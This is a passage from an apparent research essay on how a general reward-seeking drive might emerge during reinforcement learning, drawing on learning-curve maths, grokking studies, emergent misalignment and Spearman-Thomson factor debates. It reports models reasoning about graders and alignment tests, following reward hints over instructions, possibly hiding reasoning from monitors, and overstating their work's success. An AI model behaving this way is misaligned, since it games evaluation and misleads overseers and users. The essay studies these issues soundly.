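The effect of a change in $z$ on the probability is also $p(1-p)$, so the two multiply:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

When $p$ is small, successes are rare and each change in $z$ moves the probability only slightly. Halving $p$ makes learning about four times slower. The time needed to get from one probability to another is the difference between the values of

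$$-\frac{1}{p} + 2\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p}$$

at the two ends.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, compare this with supervised learning, in which the trainer shows the learner the right answer every time. The learner then doesn't have to stumble on a success, so the rate at which $z$ changes is $1-p$ and the rate at which the probability rises is $p(1-p)^2$. The times for the two kinds of learning, in the same arbitrary units, are:

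| Rise in probability of success | Learning from reward | Learning from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 2.3 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 2.5 |
| 10% to 50% | 13 | 3.1 |
| 50% to 90% | 13 | 10 |

An agent that learns from reward and starts with a 1% success rate needs about 95 units of training time to reach 10%, and only 13 more to reach 50%. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes 1,000 units to reach 10% and then 27 to reach 90%, so the steep part takes less than 3% of the total time. Progress then slows again, and going from 90% to 99% takes another 95 units.

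The behaviour in this calculation could be anything from a single keystroke to a general drive to succeed, because the equation contains only the chance of producing the behaviour and the reward for it.

The equation is a simplification that follows the average update, ignores chance, and gives the behaviour one parameter of its own. Algorithms that rescale rewards can shorten the flat stretch. The equation also doesn't fit the invented agent if that agent began with a 10% chance of success in each of its 20 environments. Going from 15% to 70% would then take about three times as long as going from 10% to 15%, but the agent did it in an eighth of the time. The equation could produce the long flat stretch if the agent had mastered two environments from the start and almost never succeeded in the other eighteen. But many of those eighteen would then have to start improving quickly at about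 the same time.

### A sudden jump in a language model

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, observed this sort of curve in Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. Their set of programming problems, DELTA, includes puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the model had to write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence of colours. The researchers invented the programming language, so the model couldn't have seen it before.

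The model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct programs did not improve it. This agrees with the equation, in which $p$ stays at zero if it starts there. The algorithm that Sun and colleagues used learns by comparing several attempts at the same puzzle, so it learns nothing when they all fail.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, still writing almost no fully correct programs. They continued training from this point but went back to rewarding only full solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate climbed rapidly, and by the end of training it solved nearly all of them.

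Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, that is less than one success per step on average. If the scarcity of successes causes the wait, reusing them should shorten it. Sun and colleagues stored the model's correct solutions and put them back into training when the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, although the climb afterwards was slower than usual.

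The kind of earlier practice also mattered. Instead of giving partial credit, Sun and colleagues tried training the model on easier puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. The model went on to master the target puzzles after practising a family that involved matching patterns of colours, but it made little progress after one that involved treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. This suggests that the model had lacked a particular skill in matching patterns. A stronger wish to pass the tests would be a poor explanation, since both families rewarded passing tests. Even with the partial-credit warm-up, the model never found a full solution to a harder family of puzzles.

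To see how far a suddenly acquired skill carries over, Sun and colleagues trained the same model on a different task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating boxes. This time the model could already solve a few of the problems, so it needed no warm-up. Near step 200 of 300, its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70%. They then tested it on three kinds of new problem.

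- On harder versions of the training problems, success fell from 50–75% at the next level of difficulty to 15–50% at the one after and single figures at the hardest.
- On new combinations of features that the model had met separately, such as a moving box together with gravity, it solved 60–70%, compared with almost none before training.
- On problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a path that repeats perfectly, it stayed near zero.

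The model had evidently learned something more general than a list of answers, because it could combine pieces of a simulator in ways it had never practised. A reusable skill in simulating collisions would explain this without a general goal. The model's failures don't prove that it lacked such a goal, since a model that had one would still fail at tasks it didn't have the skill to do.

### How the mix of problems shapes the curve

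Whether a skill arrives smoothly or suddenly can depend on the training problems alone. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified language model that had to follow a list of instructions and report where it ended up. The model could already carry out any single instruction perfectly, so it only had to learn to apply the instructions in the right order. They rewarded it only for a correct final result.

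The model could learn short lists this way, but beyond a certain length the learning signal at the start of training was exponentially weak. A model trained on a mixture of lengths could still learn longer lists, because practice on short lists made slightly longer ones learnable. Huang and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on the ratio between neighbouring lengths. The model moved steadily from one length to the next when the ratios were small, but when they were large it mastered one length, stalled for a long time, and then jumped to the next.

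As a rough illustration, suppose the model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves 35% of ten-step problems, 12% of twenty-step problems and about 0.003% of hundred-step problems. If the training set includes twenty-step problems, the model has plenty of successes to learn from at that level. If the next level after ten steps is a hundred, it has almost none. It must reach about 98% reliability per step to solve even 13% of the hundred-step problems. By then it solves 82% of the ten-step problems, so it learns less and less from them. The same multiplication makes an all-or-nothing score rise late, but here it delays the learning itself as well as the rise in the score.

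Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model on multiplication. When the training problems covered a full range of number lengths, performance improved steadily from easy problems to hard ones. With only a few widely spaced lengths, the model made no visible progress on the longer numbers for long periods, then either improved suddenly or stayed stuck.

The developer of the invented agent put the chance of a jump without a unified drive at 45%. Huang and colleagues' result suggests that this figure should depend heavily on the training set. If the tasks fall into an easy group and a much harder group, a jump is likely whatever the agent is like. If difficulty rises in small steps, a jump is more surprising and needs another explanation.

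Skills can also hold each other back. Schaul and colleagues analysed a learner with two situations, each with one correct action. One parameter affects both situations, and a change that helps in the first does harm in the second. Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the chances of acting correctly in the two, and let $s_i$ stand for $J_i(1-J_i)$, the slope from the earlier calculation. Under REINFORCE,

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = s_1\,(2s_1 - s_2)$$

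and the equation for $J_2$ is the same with the labels swapped. Without $s_2$, this would be the earlier equation, doubled because two parameters now affect $J_1$. Subtracting $s_2$ accounts for the interference. If $J_1$ is 10% and $J_2$ is 40%, then $J_1$ falls at a rate of 0.005 while $J_2$ rises at a rate of 0.094. The skill that is ahead improves and pushes the other one back. Once the learner has mastered the leading skill, its interference fades, but the other skill must now start its slow climb from an even lower level.

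Schaul and colleagues call this ray interference. In simulations with eight situations, the learner typically learned about three skills before its first plateau, and each later plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. The plateaus disappeared if each situation had its own network, or if the trainer supplied the right answers. So the plateaus require both competition between skills and learning that depends on past success.

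The resulting curve is a staircase in which each step is one narrow skill. If an agent masters 20 equally weighted environments one at a time, each step raises the average by five percentage points. Ray interference could therefore explain a sudden rise in a single environment, but it is a poor explanation for a climb in the average from 15% to 70%.

### Sudden insight in rats and mice

Psychologists had a similar argument about rats in the 1930s. A rat learning to choose a white card over a black one often does no better than chance for many trials and then quickly starts choosing correctly. Karl Lashley and Isadore Krechevsky thought the rat was trying one hypothesis after another, such as "always go left", until it found the right one. Kenneth Spence replied in 1936 that sudden solutions could come from habits that grow gradually.

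Suppose, roughly as in Spence's theory, that a rat chooses whichever side has the greater total habit strength. It starts with a 10-point preference for the left, and its preference for white over black grows by one point every ten trials. The cards change sides at random, so while the rat always goes left, it picks the correct card, white, half the time. After a hundred trials the preference for white overtakes the preference for the left, and from then on the rat always chooses white. Its success rate jumps from 50% to 100%, although its preference for white grew no faster than before. The toy network of Varma and colleagues flips for the same reason.

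The idea that insight needs a special process long outlasted this dispute. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* describes proposals by psychologists and neuroscientists that theories of gradual learning cannot explain human "aha" moments. As its title indicates, simple networks can also make such abrupt switches, even though training changes them only in small steps.

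More recently, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, let mice explore a dark maze that forked six times between the entrance and its ends, one of which had water. They reported that many mice improved abruptly from one minute to the next, which suggested sudden insight into the layout. Reviewers were not convinced, because although the main example had a clear kink in its curve, the curves of many other mice looked smooth to them. They also considered the statistical comparison between sudden and gradual learning unreliable.

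A very simple learner can produce such a kink, whether or not the mice learned the same way. In *A reinforcement-based mechanism for discontinuous learning*, Reddy (2022) simulated an agent that assigns a value to each choice at each junction. After every move, the agent shifts the value of the choice it just made slightly towards the value of what came next. The turn that leads directly to the water gains value first, then the turn before that, and so on back towards the entrance.

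This process reinforces itself, because an agent that takes the right turn more often also updates the value of that turn more often. The value so spreads back through the maze as a wave with a steep front. When the front reaches the entrance, the agent suddenly starts running straight to the water. Reddy measured this by counting direct runs with more than six correct choices in a row, an all-or-nothing score that may make the change look sharper. In about half the simulations, he could locate the change to within fewer than three trials.

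The agent's values change by small amounts throughout training, and it has no sudden insight or map of the maze. The jump depends on the maze having one direct route and many dead ends. When Reddy put the same kind of agent in a six-by-six grid, where many routes to the goal are about equally long, the value spread out in all directions and the learning curve was smooth.

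## Can a general success drive grow gradually?

Neither the most explicit model of how a general drive grows nor the limited evidence from real training supports the expectation that such a drive always appears suddenly. If general drives always did, a smooth training curve would be good evidence that none had formed, even though narrow skills can appear suddenly too.

### A model with two kinds of attempt

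*Physics of RL* models the growth of one kind of success drive, reward-seeking. The model divides an agent's attempts at a task into two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the agent thinks about how to get reward and acts on its conclusions. In any other attempt, it relies on what it has learned about that particular environment. The expected reward in one environment is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

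Here $p$ is the chance that an attempt is reward-seeking, $s$ is the average reward when it is (the reward-seeking skill), and $\ell$ is the average reward when it isn't (the local skill). If 10% of an agent's attempts are reward-seeking, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 30% of the time, the agent succeeds 33% of the time overall.

The difference $s-\ell$ is the skill gap, which is 30 percentage points in this example. Applying REINFORCE to the formula, in the same way as for a single rewarded behaviour, gives

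$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (s-\ell)\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

This is the earlier growth equation multiplied by the gap. The more a drive helps performance, the faster it grows, and a drive that hurts performance shrinks.

Each skill also improves in proportion to how often the agent uses it, and a constant called its learnability sets how fast. An agent that rarely makes reward-seeking attempts improves more slowly at them, which gives the local skill time to catch up. If both skills reach 100%, the gap disappears and $p$ stays at its current value, which could be 40%.

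In a single environment, reward-seeking can beat the local skill if it starts with an advantage and the skill improves too slowly to catch up. It can also start with no advantage and improve fast enough to pull ahead.

With more than one environment, the model also includes transfer, meaning how far a change in one environment carries over to another. The habit of thinking about reward, the skill at reward-seeking and the local skill can each transfer to a different degree. Suppose there are $N$ identical environments, and a fraction $c$ of each update to one of these carries over to every other environment. The model adds up the transfers, so that habit or skill changes $1+(N-1)c$ times as fast as it would with one environment. With 20 environments and $c = 0.5$, that is 10.5 times as fast. The equations for many identical environments are otherwise the same as for one.

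The main result in *Physics of RL* concerns critical diversity, the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training. In the case it examines, reward-seeking has an initial advantage and transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to dominate, and this relationship is almost a straight line on log-log axes.

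The reason is roughly that, when $p$ is small, the time reward-seeking needs to take off is proportional to $1/p$. The local skill doesn't transfer, so it closes the gap in about the same time however many environments there are. If reward-seeking starts out half as common, it has to grow twice as fast to take off first, which requires about twice as many environments. Simulations with up to 10,000 different environments showed a similar trend.

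Critical diversity describes only the outcome of training. Reward-seeking might end up dominant with 60 environments but not with 30, and still grow smoothly throughout the run with 60.

*Physics of RL* describes several of its own assumptions as strong and unrealistic:

- Every attempt is either reward-seeking or not.
- A single number captures the tendency to seek reward in an environment.
- Transfers add up.
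- Getting better at one kind of attempt doesn't help with the other.

The last of these is especially doubtful for a coding agent, which can use what it knows about a repository in either kind of attempt. The post notes that reward-seeking would win more easily if it could use local skill. But a commenter objected that the model has no penalty for thinking about reward, and that if reward-seeking works only by using local skill, the agent might do better to improve that skill directly.

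The post proposes testing this on language models fine-tuned to have a known skill gap and a known starting chance of reward-seeking. One test would check whether the growth is even roughly S-shaped. The curves below are therefore predictions of the model that have not been measured.

### Where the drive starts

*Physics of RL* generally assumes that $p$ starts very small, since the emergence of a drive that is already common wouldn't be very interesting. The shape of the curve depends mostly on this assumption. The table gives times in the same arbitrary units as before, with the skill gap held at 100 percentage points. A gap of 10 points would make them all ten times longer.

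| Starting chance of reward-seeking | Time to reach 50% | Time from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 108 | 6.5 |
| 5% | 25 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A drive that starts at 20% has no plateau. It takes as long to grow from 20% to 50% as from 50% to 80%, and even at its fastest it grows only 2.4 times as fast as at the start. A drive that starts at 1% eventually grows more than 600 times as fast as at the start.

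Growth like this may barely show up in the training curve. If reward-seeking attempts succeed 10 percentage points more often than others, a rise in $p$ from 20% to 80% adds only six points to the agent's success rate. A developer watching for a jump could easily miss this growth.

A language model can have such tendencies before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic argues that earlier stages of training, including practice on example answers, give the model dispositions that reinforcement learning then strengthens or weakens. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, to imitate two invented characters. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses to answer those labeled B. Bob does the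 reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The chance that the model answered as Alice rose to nearly 100%. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 40% to 63% with label A and fell from 40% to zero with label B. The original Gemma model had scored about 65%, so the reinforcement learning had mostly selected an existing disposition and taught the model little new. A disposition that starts at 50% is already at the steepest point of the growth curve, so the equation predicts it will rise at once and then slow down.

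The experiment also shows how a measurement can make a gradual change in disposition look sudden. Barzdukas and colleagues had tested accuracy at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. They later realised that this seemed to magnify small imbalances between the characters. Suppose the chance of answering as Alice rises slowly from 45% to 55%. At temperature zero, the model always answers as Bob until that chance passes 50%, then always as Alice. When the researchers let the model choose tokens in proportion to their probabilities, accuracy on label A rose from about 30% to 60%, roughly as expected when Alice's share doubles.

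The starting mix also affects which of two equally successful dispositions takes over. Suppose a general drive produces 6% of an agent's attempts and a set of heuristics produces 4%. Both always succeed, and all other attempts fail. Under REINFORCE, each disposition grows in proportion to both how often the agent uses it and how well it does, so the drive's lead keeps widening. Barzdukas and colleagues prove this for a simplified model. Geodesic ran simulations that started with different mixtures of an aligned and a misaligned motive, both of which produced the same behaviour in training. The runs' training performance was indistinguishable, but different motives came to dominate.

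This part of the theory depends on the training algorithm. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) derives how the balance between two equally correct solutions changes under three common methods. With STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, the solution that is more common at the start becomes dominant. With GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem, the ratio between the two stays about the same apart from random drift. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, evens them out. Geodesic, however, expected GRPO to behave much like its own model. The exact times in the table therefore shouldn't be applied to other algorithms. Still, under any method that learns from the agent's own attempts, successes come sooner when the drive is already common.

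### Does transfer make the onset sharper?

There is a good argument that a general drive should appear more abruptly than a narrow skill. Each time the drive succeeds in one environment, it becomes more likely to operate in the others, where further successes strengthen it again. A heuristic that works in only one environment is not reinforced by success elsewhere. With enough environments, the drive should spread much like a chain reaction.

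In the model, transfer makes the drive grow faster, but when the environments are identical and the skill gap stays fixed, it shortens the wait and the climb by the same factor. With the 10.5-fold speed-up from the earlier example, a drive that starts at 1% reaches 50% after about 10 units instead of 108, and then takes 0.6 units instead of 6.5 to reach 80%. The wait is still about 17 times as long as that part of the climb. A drive that starts at 20% still has no plateau. On a plot of a fixed number of training steps, the climb would look steeper and come earlier, after a much shorter flat stretch.

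Environments usually differ, and this can even make the drive's rise in a single environment less abrupt. Suppose the drive starts at 0.1% in one environment. Without transfer from other environments, it would take far longer to get from 0.1% to 10% than from 10% to 90%, as in the earlier calculation. If the drive is already common elsewhere, transfer may raise its logit here at a steady rate. While transfer dominates, the two stages take about equally long, because the drive's growth no longer depends on its rare successes in this environment. However, transfer can also bring the rises in different environments closer together, which would make the average curve steeper than if the drive grew independently in each one.

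The argument for a sharp onset is more convincing if the skill gap itself changes. If reward-seeking accounts for 20% of attempts but succeeds no more often than the local skill, the growth equation gives a rate of zero. With a gap of one percentage point, the rise from 20% to 50% would take about 650 units, and with a gap of 50 points it would take 13. If reward-seeking skill transfers well and improves suddenly, the drive could stay near 20% for a long time, because the skill took time to learn, and then spread quickly.

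In the model, a general drive can grow gradually or abruptly, depending on how common it is at the start and how its advantage develops. This affects the earlier estimate for the invented agent, which made a jump 50% likely with a unified drive and 45% likely without one. Suppose the developer tests the agent before reinforcement learning and finds that it already pursues success in a fifth of its attempts, with a clear advantage. The drive would then probably grow without a jump. The agent's success rate could still jump for other reasons, such as a sudden improvement in a shared capability, but those reasons apply with or without the drive. The 50% should therefore fall towards 45%, and a jump would be almost no evidence about whether the agent has a unified drive.

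### Reasoning about graders in o3

The closest anyone has come to observing a success drive grow in a large commercial model is a study of OpenAI's o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make the model more capable, before any safety training. They searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", which they define as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code.

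In 2025, Schoen and colleagues noticed that the released o3 sometimes wrote things like "This looks like a test of alignment", and that such thoughts affected how often it misbehaved. The 2026 post traces this back through training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no alignment tests. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero, but the broader category of metagaming rose on both kinds of test.

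Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. In one scenario, which tests whether the model will falsify a treatment plant's records, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Over this part of training, the model also did not get significantly better at identifying which records of past interactions came from evaluations. It had apparently just become more inclined to think about evaluation. This is some evidence that the rise did not merely reflect a better shared capability.

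Two values can't show the shape of the rise from 2% to 20.6%. Halfway through the period, the habit would have reached only about 4% if it followed the $p^2(1-p)^2$ rule with a fixed advantage, or 11% if it rose in a straight line. We would need many checkpoints in between to tell a late jump from either of these. The steady increase in the record-falsification scenario is better evidence for gradual growth, but it comes from a single scenario and includes only what the model wrote down.

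*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* has the same limitation. It compares an early and a late checkpoint from capabilities training, along with the released o3. The model had to output a number, and the prompt hinted that an odd number would earn reward, which conflicted with the direct instruction. Across several wordings, the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released model. It also did so when the hint was written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. The model did not follow the hint when the prompt labelled the number as a cost or loss, so it was not just copying whatever number the prompt mentioned.

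These results look more like pursuit of reward than a collection of unrelated tricks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking* compared checkpoints from the same training run in a different way, and its results also support this interpretation. But there are reasons to hesitate before calling this a single drive.

The tendency depended heavily on the situation. In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment. Reasoning about evaluation rose significantly over training in this version, but not when they said that scoring *below* the threshold would prevent deployment. A unified drive could explain the difference, since in the second version doing well on the questions also gets the model deployed, so it has little to reason about. A heuristic that responds to conflicts in the instructions could also explain it.

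Later safety training also affected metagaming differently across scenarios. Between the end of capabilities training and the released model, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the record-falsification scenario, hardly changed in an impossible coding task (62.1% to 58.3%), and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test with the deployment threshold. If a single drive had become weaker or stronger, metagaming would more likely have moved in the same direction in every scenario. However, the model may have learned to stop writing down some of its reasoning, which would make these rates harder to compare. Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise this possibility and were still working on a way to distinguish a real change in metagaming from a change in what the model writes down.

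Schoen and Nitishinskaya also could not always infer from the model's written reasoning why it misbehaved. The model would go through many guesses about what the graders wanted. In one scenario, it thought more and more about oversight and reward, but its rate of misbehaviour ended up close to where it had started. In a comment under *A Toy Environment*, one of the researchers rejects the idea that the late checkpoint was clearly just seeking reward in each task. The model might have been seeking reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the researcher concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

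In *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a critic distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit", which is close to the distinction between heuristics and a success drive. The critic thinks that many familiar faults of current models are reflexes. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus can acknowledge that a user dislikes having work presented as more successful than it is, and then keep doing it. A model that wanted to satisfy the user, or even just to appear to, would stop.

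One of the metagaming researchers replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and the critic said their own view already included this. The remaining dispute is how far this flexible pursuit of the grader's wishes extends beyond graded tasks. If it is confined to graded tasks, the o3 results show a tendency that grew during training and covers more than one task, but not a drive that governs the model's behaviour everywhere.

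### The disputed transition in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is another case in which a model acquires a broad trait. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code could also make it misbehave in unrelated situations. The trait extends far beyond the examples that produced it, though it isn't a success drive. If such traits always formed through a sudden internal change, that would be some evidence that general dispositions arrive abruptly.

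Turner and colleagues (2025) found this kind of change when they reproduced emergent misalignment by training only a very small set of added parameters, called an adapter. The model shifted sharply between an aligned and a misaligned state. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same transition in Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with about 14 billion parameters. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and saved the adapter every five steps.

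To look for a sudden change of direction, the researchers compared each saved adapter with the ones five steps before and after it. If training moves the parameters in a straight line, the earlier and later points lie in opposite directions from the current one, and the measure is −1. If training turns back on itself, the measure is +1. During the first phase, the measure spiked near step 200, but the spike didn't match a rise in harmful answers. It also didn't recur in the later phases, where the measure went up and down throughout, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

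Rao and colleagues reproduced the harmful behaviour, and it appeared quickly. They asked every 25th checkpoint eight harmless questions, 50 times each. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The alignment cutoff is another pass mark, so a steady fall in the average alignment score could show up as a sudden rise in misaligned answers. Plotting the average score as well would be an easy way to check this.

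The model's recovery was misleading in a different way, because much of its apparent speed and permanence came from a superficial difference between the datasets. After only 40 examples of safe advice, the rate of misaligned answers dropped sharply, and further training on risky advice didn't seem to raise it again. But Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

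These results weaken the case for an abrupt internal transition but don't settle the question. Rao and colleagues tested one model and used mainly one dataset. They also compared the spike in the small adapter with misalignment rates from a larger adapter, so the mismatch in timing is not a clean test of the original claim. Both teams trained their models on example answers, not on rewards. A model that is shown the target behaviour in every example can learn it without depending on rare successes, so even a clear result either way would be weak evidence of how quickly the same trait would grow under reinforcement learning.

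## Do simultaneous jumps in many environments show a single goal?

A narrow skill can explain a jump in one environment, but fifteen narrow skills are unlikely to appear within the same few hundred training steps. When an agent starts to succeed in fifteen unrelated environments that close together, the jumps usually have a common cause, though it need not be a single goal. The cause could be a shared capability, such as using tools correctly, or something outside the agent, such as a change in the training settings.

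To see how quickly coincidence becomes implausible, suppose each environment's jump came at a random time in the run, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ jumps would all fall within some stretch covering a fraction $w$ of the run is

$$n w^{n-1} - (n-1) w^n$$

If each environment's jump came at an independent, uniformly random time in training, the chance that all the jumps would fall within some stretch covering 5% of training is about 10% with two environments, 0.7% with three and 0.003% with five. The developer has to plot each environment separately to count the jumps, because the average across environments can jump when only some of them do.

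The jumps may not be independent, though. Michaud and colleagues' model implies that an agent can acquire separate skills at the same point in training if they are equally difficult and it practises them equally often. The training schedule would then explain why the jumps coincide, without any connection between the skills inside the agent.

### A joint jump without rewards

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model whose scores on two tests jumped together, although it had never received a reward. They trained Index-1.9B, a small language model from the Chinese video company Bilibili, to predict the next token of mostly Chinese and English text. During training, they tested it on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and MMLU, a similar set in English. Guessing gets about 25% on either test.

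For the first trillion tokens, the model's scores stayed around 27 on C-Eval and 26 on MMLU. Between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, they rose to about 36 and 33. Li and colleagues say they cannot yet explain the jump. They suggest that good data combined with a high, steady learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, made it possible. But neither the data mixture nor the learning rate changed before or during the jump, so this doesn't explain the timing.

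A drive to succeed would be a strange explanation, because the model had no grader and no tasks to carry out. It may have picked up knowledge or a reading skill that both exams need. It may also have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, which separated Zhao and colleagues' better models from their worse ones.

With only two tests, the jumps could have coincided by chance. If they had come at independent random times in the 2.8-trillion-token run, they would have fallen within 200 billion tokens of each other about 14% of the time. But the tests are so alike that a common cause still seems more likely than a coincidence.

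In another experiment, Li and colleagues knew the common cause because they introduced it. They trained two branches from one checkpoint for 50,000 steps each, identical except that one also received 7% instruction data, meaning examples of instructions with suitable responses.

| Test | Without instruction data | With instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in English) | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 43.6 | 52.4 |
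| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 12.8 | 28.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.2 | 18.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 63.2 | 57.8 |

Scores also rose on the three tests that the table leaves out, so a single change in the data improved exam answers, mathematics and programming together. The comparison rules out every explanation that applies equally to both branches, such as the training schedule, but it doesn't show what changed inside the model. Both branches improved sharply when Li and colleagues began lowering the learning rate and using more curated text, so a developer who saw only one branch could have mistaken a change of settings for a change in the model's aims.

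### How a shared capability multiplies separate heuristics

Suppose the invented agent has heuristics that would solve 75% of its tasks if its tool calls worked. Early in training, it formats its calls correctly in 20% of attempts, so it succeeds at 15% of its tasks (0.20 × 75%). Once it learns to format them correctly in 93% of attempts, its success rate rises to about 70%, although its heuristics are no better than before and it has no new goal.

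If better tool use explains the jumps, it should multiply every environment's success rate by the same factor, so an environment with weak heuristics would stay far behind one with strong heuristics. A success drive could instead bring the two environments closer together. The table compares the two explanations, assuming that the drive controls 85% of attempts in both environments and succeeds in 80% of those.

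| | Before the jump | After better tool use | After a drive takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong heuristics | 18% | 84% | 71% |
| Weak heuristics | 6% | 28% | 69% |

The difference is only suggestive, because equal success is a strong assumption. A drive that has to work through the agent's existing heuristics would also do much better where those heuristics work well.

Wide transfer doesn't identify a goal either. The commenter on *Physics of RL* who brought up arithmetic used it as a counterexample to defining reward-seeking as whatever works across environments, and another commenter thought most abstract reasoning skills would be counterexamples too. *Physics of RL* notes that much of its analysis applies equally to any other pattern of thought that helps in enough of the training environments. So even if a joint rise fitted its equations perfectly, we still wouldn't know which pattern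 had spread. One of its proposed experiments would measure separately how far skills and reasoning about reward transfer to environments outside training.

### Spearman's general factor and Thomson's dice

Psychologists studying intelligence had a similar dispute early in the twentieth century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman inferred that a single general factor contributes to every test, alongside a specific factor for each one. His evidence was a regular pattern in the correlations. If $r_{13}$ is the correlation between tests 1 and 3, a single general factor implies that

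$$\frac{r_{13}}{r_{14}} = \frac{r_{23}}{r_{24}}$$

and likewise for any other four tests. Spearman argued that factors common to only some of the tests would produce separate clusters of high correlations instead.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that this argument assumes that the clusters don't overlap. He demonstrated the problem with dice. Each die stood for one factor, and a test score was the sum of the dice that counted towards that test. If two tests use $n_1$ and $n_2$ dice and have $c$ of them in common, the correlation between their scores is

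$$r = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

For example, one of his tests used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, which gives a correlation of 0.244.

Thomson designed ten tests that depended on 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but none towards more than five. The correlations between the tests nevertheless differed by an average of only 0.016 from those of a set with a true general factor. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand people to tell the two sets apart. He and his students then threw the dice for an imaginary class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's own test for a general factor.

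Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability didn't exist. He had shown only that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish a general factor from overlapping ones. He also acknowledged that he had arranged the dice deliberately.

The same ambiguity can arise with an agent's heuristics. Suppose there are four environments and six heuristics, each used in a different pair of environments. Each environment then uses three heuristics and shares one with each of the others. A developer trains the agent many times from different random seeds. In each run, the agent has the same chance of learning each heuristic, independently of the others, and its score in an environment is the number of that environment's heuristics it has learned. By Thomson's formula, the correlation between scores in any two environments is 1/√(3 × 3), or one third.

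The agent could instead have one general skill that counts in all four environments, plus two separate heuristics for each. Any two environments would again share one of their three components, so every correlation would again be one third. The developer therefore can't tell from the table of correlations which kind of agent they have.

Overlapping heuristics can also make performance in the environments jump together. Suppose an agent learns the six paired heuristics, one every thousand steps, and needs all three of an environment's heuristics to succeed there. After 4,000 steps it still lacks two heuristics. At least three environments need one or both of those, so it can succeed in at most one environment. By step 6,000 it succeeds in all four. Therefore, whatever order it learns the heuristics in, it starts to succeed in at least three of the four environments during the last third of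 training.

The effect is stronger with more environments. With 20 environments, and one heuristic for each pair that works only in those two, there are 190 heuristics, and each environment needs 19 of them. If the agent learns them in random order, its average success rate rises from about 15% with 173 heuristics to 73% with 187. This is roughly the invented agent's climb, although this agent would have started near zero instead of at 10%.

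Thomson later developed a random version of his model, in which the mind contains a large pool of small "bonds" and each test draws on a random sample of them. If two tests draw on fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the pool, their expected correlation is $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$, which fits Spearman's pattern exactly. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman by arguing that a bond that can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson had only divided the general factor into small parts.

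This objection is reasonable against the random version but not against the 1916 dice, since none of those dice counted towards more than half the tests. The dispute was still going in 2009, when *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn) took Thomson's side and argued that the data had never required Spearman's interpretation.

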